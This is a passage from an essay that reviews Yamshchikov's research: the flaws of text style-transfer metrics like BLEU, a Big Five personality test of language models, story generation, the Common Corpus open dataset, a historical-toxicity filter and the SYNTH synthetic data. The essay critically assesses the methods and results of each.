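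An experiment could have settled how much the program contributes. One group would read passages the critic accepted and another would read passages it rejected, both presented as a madman's diary. If the two groups found equal meaning in what they read, the persona would account for all of it. A similar comparison, with and without the persona, would test the team's claim that treating the program as a mad poet "generally improves the text generation". The project's most inventive idea, the diary, came from people. Without such experiments, the project is good evidence that readers are generous but weak evidence that the program is creative.

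All of these systems are now outdated. In 2020 Agafonova and colleagues wrote that the best models managed only a few connected sentences, but the models of late 2026 can keep a plot and a narrator consistent over many pages. They can also write a mad narrator whose confusion follows a plan, as Gogol's does. *Advertising with AI*, an essay in *Electronic Book Review* about books written with ChatGPT, observes that people still do much of the work of turning generated text into books. In music, however, machines do more of the work than they did when Yamshchikov had to write his own backing tracks. In HSE Design's talk *The Musician Disappears* (2025), someone who plays no instrument and can't read music describes ending up recording songs anyway. The talk opens with a quotation from Yegor Letov, who was ashamed that he couldn't really play.

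## What his research papers measured and built

Software can repaint a photograph of a house in the style of Van Gogh and keep the house recognisable. By 2018 several groups were working on text style transfer, the equivalent for sentences. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018) pointed out in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?* that these groups had given one name to several different problems. Yamshchikov wrote this paper and his later ones with others, so he shares the conclusions with his co-authors.

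### Why style and meaning are hard to separate

Many of the programs turned positive customer reviews into negative ones, or the reverse, and their makers called the sentiment "style". Tikhonov and Yamshchikov objected that "this place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy" have the same style and different meanings. If "great" counts as style, the meaning that remains is "this place has candy", so "this place has cotton candy" preserves it perfectly, while "that fella sells awful caramels" does not.

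Training often adds a meaning score and a style score into one total, which is also a problem because the total doesn't show which error is larger. For example, a hypothetical rewrite with a meaning error of 0.1 and a style error of 0.5 gets the same total as one with the errors swapped, even though the first mostly keeps the meaning and misses the style, while the second gets closer to the style but changes the meaning.

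They proposed that a style must allow a text to be assigned to some category, and that any information must be expressible in any style. Sentiment fails the second condition because nobody can report awful candy in a "positive" style. Taken strictly, that condition also excludes much of what people ordinarily call style, such as the sonnet form, since it would be hard to put a table of tax rates into a sonnet.

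### How a copy gets a good score

Researchers usually used a classifier to check whether a style transfer program's output had the new style, and estimated how much meaning was preserved with BLEU, which measures the word overlap between input and output. *Style Transfer for Texts* (Tikhonov, Shibaev et al., 2019), which Yamshchikov co-wrote, showed that this method can be badly misleading.

One of their programs turned "even the water tasted horrible" into "even the water tasted great". The output keeps four of the five words, three of the four word pairs, two of the three sequences of three words and one of the two sequences of four. Its BLEU score against the input is therefore the fourth root of (4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2), or about 0.67. A program that returns the input unchanged scores 1, the maximum.

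Comparing the output with a human's rewrite helps less than one would hope. If the human also wrote "even the water tasted great", the lazy copy still gets 0.67, while "The tap water was lovely", a fair rewrite, gets zero because it shares no two consecutive words with the human's version.

The classifier would reject the copy, since its sentiment hasn't changed, but the team found a way to game both measures at once. They replaced each output that the classifier rejected with a duplicate of an accepted output from the same batch, choosing the one with the highest BLEU against the input. A review praising the pizza might then become a complaint about the coffee. Measured accuracy rose to 100%, BLEU against the input stayed within its usual range, and BLEU against human rewrites went up.

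They also trained each program from scratch five times, using the same design and data. Because training involves chance, accuracy still differed by up to 5 percentage points between runs, and BLEU by up to 8. A three-point lead over a rival in a single run could therefore be entirely luck. The error margins of several leading programs overlapped, so nobody could say which was best.

The team's new programs beat the others on BLEU against human rewrites, one of the measures the team had just shown to be open to manipulation. The team's list of successful outputs includes "i dumb their flavored coffee", made from "i love their flavored coffee".

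### Asking people what sentences mean

In *Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (2020), Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues compared thirteen automatic measures of meaning with human judgement. More than 300 native English speakers rated 14,000 pairs of sentences from 1 to 5 for similarity of meaning. Half the pairs were related (paraphrases, Bible translations, formal and informal versions, reviews with the sentiment reversed) and half were random.

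The measure that came out best was Word Mover Distance. It represents each word as an embedding and calculates the least total movement needed to turn the words of one sentence into those of the other. Some of the averages:

| Pairs | People (higher is closer) | BLEU (higher is closer) | Word Mover Distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and informal versions | 3.83 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
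| Short paraphrases | 3.60 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Reviews with sentiment reversed | 2.68 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Random pairs of reviews | 2.14 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

People rated the reversed reviews lowest of all the related pairs. This is good support for the 2018 argument, because it means readers treat sentiment as part of the meaning. BLEU wrongly scored the reversed reviews far above the paraphrases.

The team recommended Word Mover Distance because it had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings, against 0.72 for BLEU. (Counting shared words reached 0.89.) But Word Mover Distance makes the same mistake as BLEU in the table, probably because "great" and "awful" turn up in similar sentences and so have similar embeddings. The 0.92 also mostly reflects how easy it is to tell related sentences from unrelated ones. It compares the averages of fourteen sets of pairs, seven of which are random. Without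 the random sets, the published averages give a correlation below 0.1 for both measures, though seven averages are too few to rank the measures. Yamshchikov and colleagues conceded that there was no "silver bullet" and that no measure matched human judgement.

### A personality test for language models

In *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues (2024) gave a personality questionnaire to the language models GPT-4 (OpenAI), Llama 2 (Meta) and Mixtral (Mistral). Yamshchikov is the last-named of the four authors. The questionnaire, IPIP-NEO-120, uses 120 statements, such as "I believe that I am better than others", to measure the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. The models had to answer each statement with a number from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), which seems to avoid the difficulty of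 scoring text.

The team used two versions of the prompt, one of which added "Answer as if you were a person", and three temperatures, the setting that makes a model's word choices more or less random. They ran each combination five times. With the first prompt and the middle temperature, the scores were:

| Trait | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 2.23 | 3.33 | 2.04 |
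| Extraversion | 3.80 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Openness | 3.43 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.22 | 2.67 | 4.50 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.24 | 3.08 | 4.58 |

Some of these differences, such as Llama 2's low agreeableness, are large and held up in every condition, but others did not. The team called GPT-4 the most extraverted of the three, but Mixtral scored higher in four of the six conditions. The extra sentence in the prompt raised Llama 2's extraversion from 3.33 to 3.58 and lowered Mixtral's openness from 3.75 to 3.46. The repeated runs don't help much in judging stability, because the reported variation for Llama 2 and Mixtral is zero throughout, even at temperatures that should produce some.

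A score on this test doesn't show that a model has a personality. Psychologists trust such questionnaires for people because the answers fit other evidence, such as how acquaintances describe the person. The study had no comparable evidence for the models. For example, it did not check whether Mixtral was more agreeable than Llama 2 in conversation. A model can also get a neutral score by giving the same answer to every item. Personality questionnaires usually include reverse-scored statements, on which an answer of 4 counts as 2. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything averages 3. This could partly explain Llama 2's "neutral profile".

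The team wrote that language models "do not exhibit agency of any kind" and used "personality" only to describe how a model's output resembles text written by people. They cared about the trait scores because users may perceive a personality anyway, and a company might want a tutor to have a different manner from a healthcare robot. Later research also found that models expressed different personalities when interview questions were phrased differently, according to *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, a 2025 paper on setting traits through prompts.

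### The storytelling paper

In *What is Wrong with Language Models that Can Not Tell a Story?*, Yamshchikov and Tikhonov (2022) argued that the inability to generate long, interesting stories was holding back language technology and perhaps AI as a whole. Stories depend on causes and effects, which language models handled badly. People also remember stories better than facts, so a machine that can't tell stories will be dull to talk to.

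They blamed three shortages:

- **Data.** Collections of stories were small, short or mostly in English. One well-known set had 50,000 stories of five sentences each. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov had helped to build a broader one, StoryDB, with stories in 42 languages.
- **Evaluation.** They went through a survey of 23 papers on creative text generation. Thirteen measured fluency, but only ten measured coherence and seven novelty. No type of measure was both fully automatic and suitable for judging a narrative.
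- **Concepts.** Researchers had no agreed way of representing a plot. Some treated a story as a structure, others as a simulation, a changing network of relationships between characters, or a device for producing suspense.

They concluded that the weakness of the prevailing approach was qualitative and "can not be healed by quantitative means", meaning that more data and computing power would not fix it.

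The paper came out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and this part of it has held up poorly. Within weeks, *The Next Chapter* (2023) reported that GPT-3, a large general-purpose model, wrote much better stories than earlier specialised systems, though it sometimes copied chunks of its prompt. Developers have since got models to sustain long plots by training them on human feedback as well as increasing their scale, without first needing an agreed theory of narrative.

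The complaint about evaluation has held up better. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) still said that a good story is hard to define and that automatic scores match human judgement poorly. It also said that models often struggle with coherence, but the studies it cited for this are from 2019 to 2023, which makes them weak evidence about current models.

Models may even have learned some of the missing concepts on their own. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found parts of three small and medium-sized models that were more active on text with strong narrative features. When the researchers switched off selected parts, the models' predictions worsened more on stories than on other text, and their writing became less story-like. It is still unclear how these parts relate to any theory of narrative.

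### Common Corpus and its idea of ethical data

Since 2024 much of Yamshchikov's published work has been on training data, which is the business of his company, Pleias. Its largest product is a collection of about two trillion tokens, which *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) described as the largest fully open dataset for pre-training. Yamshchikov is the last of the ten named authors.

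The team uses "ethical" mainly to mean that anyone may legally reuse the text, either because it is out of copyright or because its licence permits use for any purpose without asking. When a book's status was unclear, the team required a non-American author to have been dead for 70 years or an American author's work to be at least 95 years old. If they couldn't identify the author, they generally kept only titles from before 1884. Public-domain text, including out-of-copyright works, makes up 57% of the total.

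| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886 | Old books and newspapers |
| Open Government | 407 | Laws, court cases, patents, company filings |
| Open Code | 283 | Computer programs |
| Open Science | 281 | Papers and theses |
| Open Web | 73 | Wikipedia, forums, YouTube transcripts |
| Open Semantic | 68 | Facts from the database Wikidata |

Much of the old material came from scans in which software had misread many letters. The team built tools to find and correct these errors. They also replaced phone numbers, email addresses and similar details with realistic fake ones. Standard software spotted phone numbers in only 55–60% of the texts that contained them. The team's additions raised this to 85%, so some real numbers probably remain.

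The legal case for such a collection is strong. Publishers have sued AI companies over training data, and Langlais and colleagues list several datasets that disappeared after complaints, which made earlier research impossible to repeat. An open collection also lets outsiders check what a model was trained on.

"Ethical" is a stronger claim than "legal", however. A scientist who released a paper under an open licence ten years ago may not have expected it to be used to train a chatbot, and many of these licences require credit, which a model's answers rarely include. The cleaning also complicates the claim of openness, because the program that corrects scanning errors is a version of Meta's Llama 3, whose training data is not public. On badly damaged pages, the program may rewrite the text instead of correcting it.

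### What open data costs

The team trained two small models on Common Corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and concluded that the models performed about as well as others of their size. The tests offered two options per question, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Test | Pleias 350M | Gemma 3 270M | Pleias 1.2B | Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 1B |
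|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (MultiBLiMP) | 0.774 | 0.762 | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.699 |
| Choosing the right story ending (XStoryCloze) | 0.509 | 0.533 | 0.526 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (XCOPA) | 0.533 | 0.544 | 0.541 | 0.593 | 0.518 |

"Comparably" is fair for grammar, where the Pleias models matched Google's Gemma across about a hundred languages. On the other two tests, the smaller model was barely better than chance and the larger one was clearly behind Gemma. The Pleias models' lead over OLMo, another model with public training data, is due in large part to the choice of languages. OLMo was trained mainly on English, and on English story endings it scored 0.704 to Pleias's 0.617.

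These results are consistent with the usual objection that open licensing makes a model worse, but they don't prove it, because the models also differ in design and in how much text they learned from. The amount of text is a clearer problem. Recent large models learned from 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that their two trillion are enough only for small models.

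Coverage is also uneven, with English supplying almost half of the tokens and Russian about half of one percent. The collection has many nineteenth-century newspapers but little of the everyday modern writing found on the web. This makes it somewhat useful as a supplement, since fewer than 2% of the pages from the leading websites in FineWeb, a popular web collection, also appear in it.

### Old newspapers and old prejudices

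A model trained on nineteenth-century newspapers may learn their racism. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), on which Yamshchikov was the third of four authors, presents a filter for this problem. Filters made for the modern web did badly on old newspapers. One reacted to capital letters and to words such as "army", and a simple list of banned words would have removed harmless items about female dogs.

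The team had Llama 3.1 rate two million passages from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. They then trained a much smaller program, Celadon, to imitate the ratings. Celadon processes 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes 3.4 hours. Violence was the most common problem. On each of the other dimensions, generally under 5% of passages scored above 0.

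Because open text is scarce, the team wanted to discard as little as possible. Mildly offensive passages would get a content warning, and another program would rewrite the worst ones. Rewriting makes sense for training a chatbot but is bad for a historian, who needs to know what the newspaper printed. The human check on the ratings was also limited, since people annotated only about 15 passages. The team used these to choose and instruct the model that rated the other two million.

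Arnett and colleagues describe this work on offensive and biased output as safety work. It does not address existential risk, since filtering out racist newspapers would not help keep a highly capable AI system under human control. Unreliable BLEU scores and gaps in a dataset are not evidence for or against that risk either.

### From old text to artificial text

Pleias's later models rely on synthetic text, which is text that other models wrote. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, April 2025), again with Yamshchikov as last-named author, presented two small models for answering questions from documents. A search program finds relevant passages, and the model writes an answer with literal quotations from them. The team reported that the models beat others with fewer than 4 billion parameters on two standard tests and were competitive with some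 of 7 or 8 billion. The quotations make an answer easier to check, but a model can still quote a passage accurately and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

In September 2026, *It's All Training* introduced SYNTH, almost 80 billion tokens of artificial questions, answers and reasoning based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The work came from Pleias, Yamshchikov's institute CAIRO and seven other institutions, but his own authorship is unconfirmed.

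This study tested the value of the data much more directly than the Common Corpus comparison had. The researchers trained three models of 600 million parameters with the same design, one on SYNTH, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents from the web. They gave the last two extra training in answering questions, but the SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. Pleias's models, trained on less than a hundredth as much text as Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3, came within 4.7 points of it on multiple-choice questions and 0.7 on open-ended ones. They did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect from so few articles.

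SYNTH partly answers the objection that training on open data makes models perform worse, but it again raises the question of where the data comes from. A version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote the questions, and a leading commercial-scale model supplied the examples from which another program learned to write answers. Those models had already been trained on enormous datasets of their own, which aren't included in the count of 80 billion tokens. The articles behind SYNTH are openly licensed, but the ability to turn them into questions and answers came partly from data that Pleias did not collect and can't vouch for.
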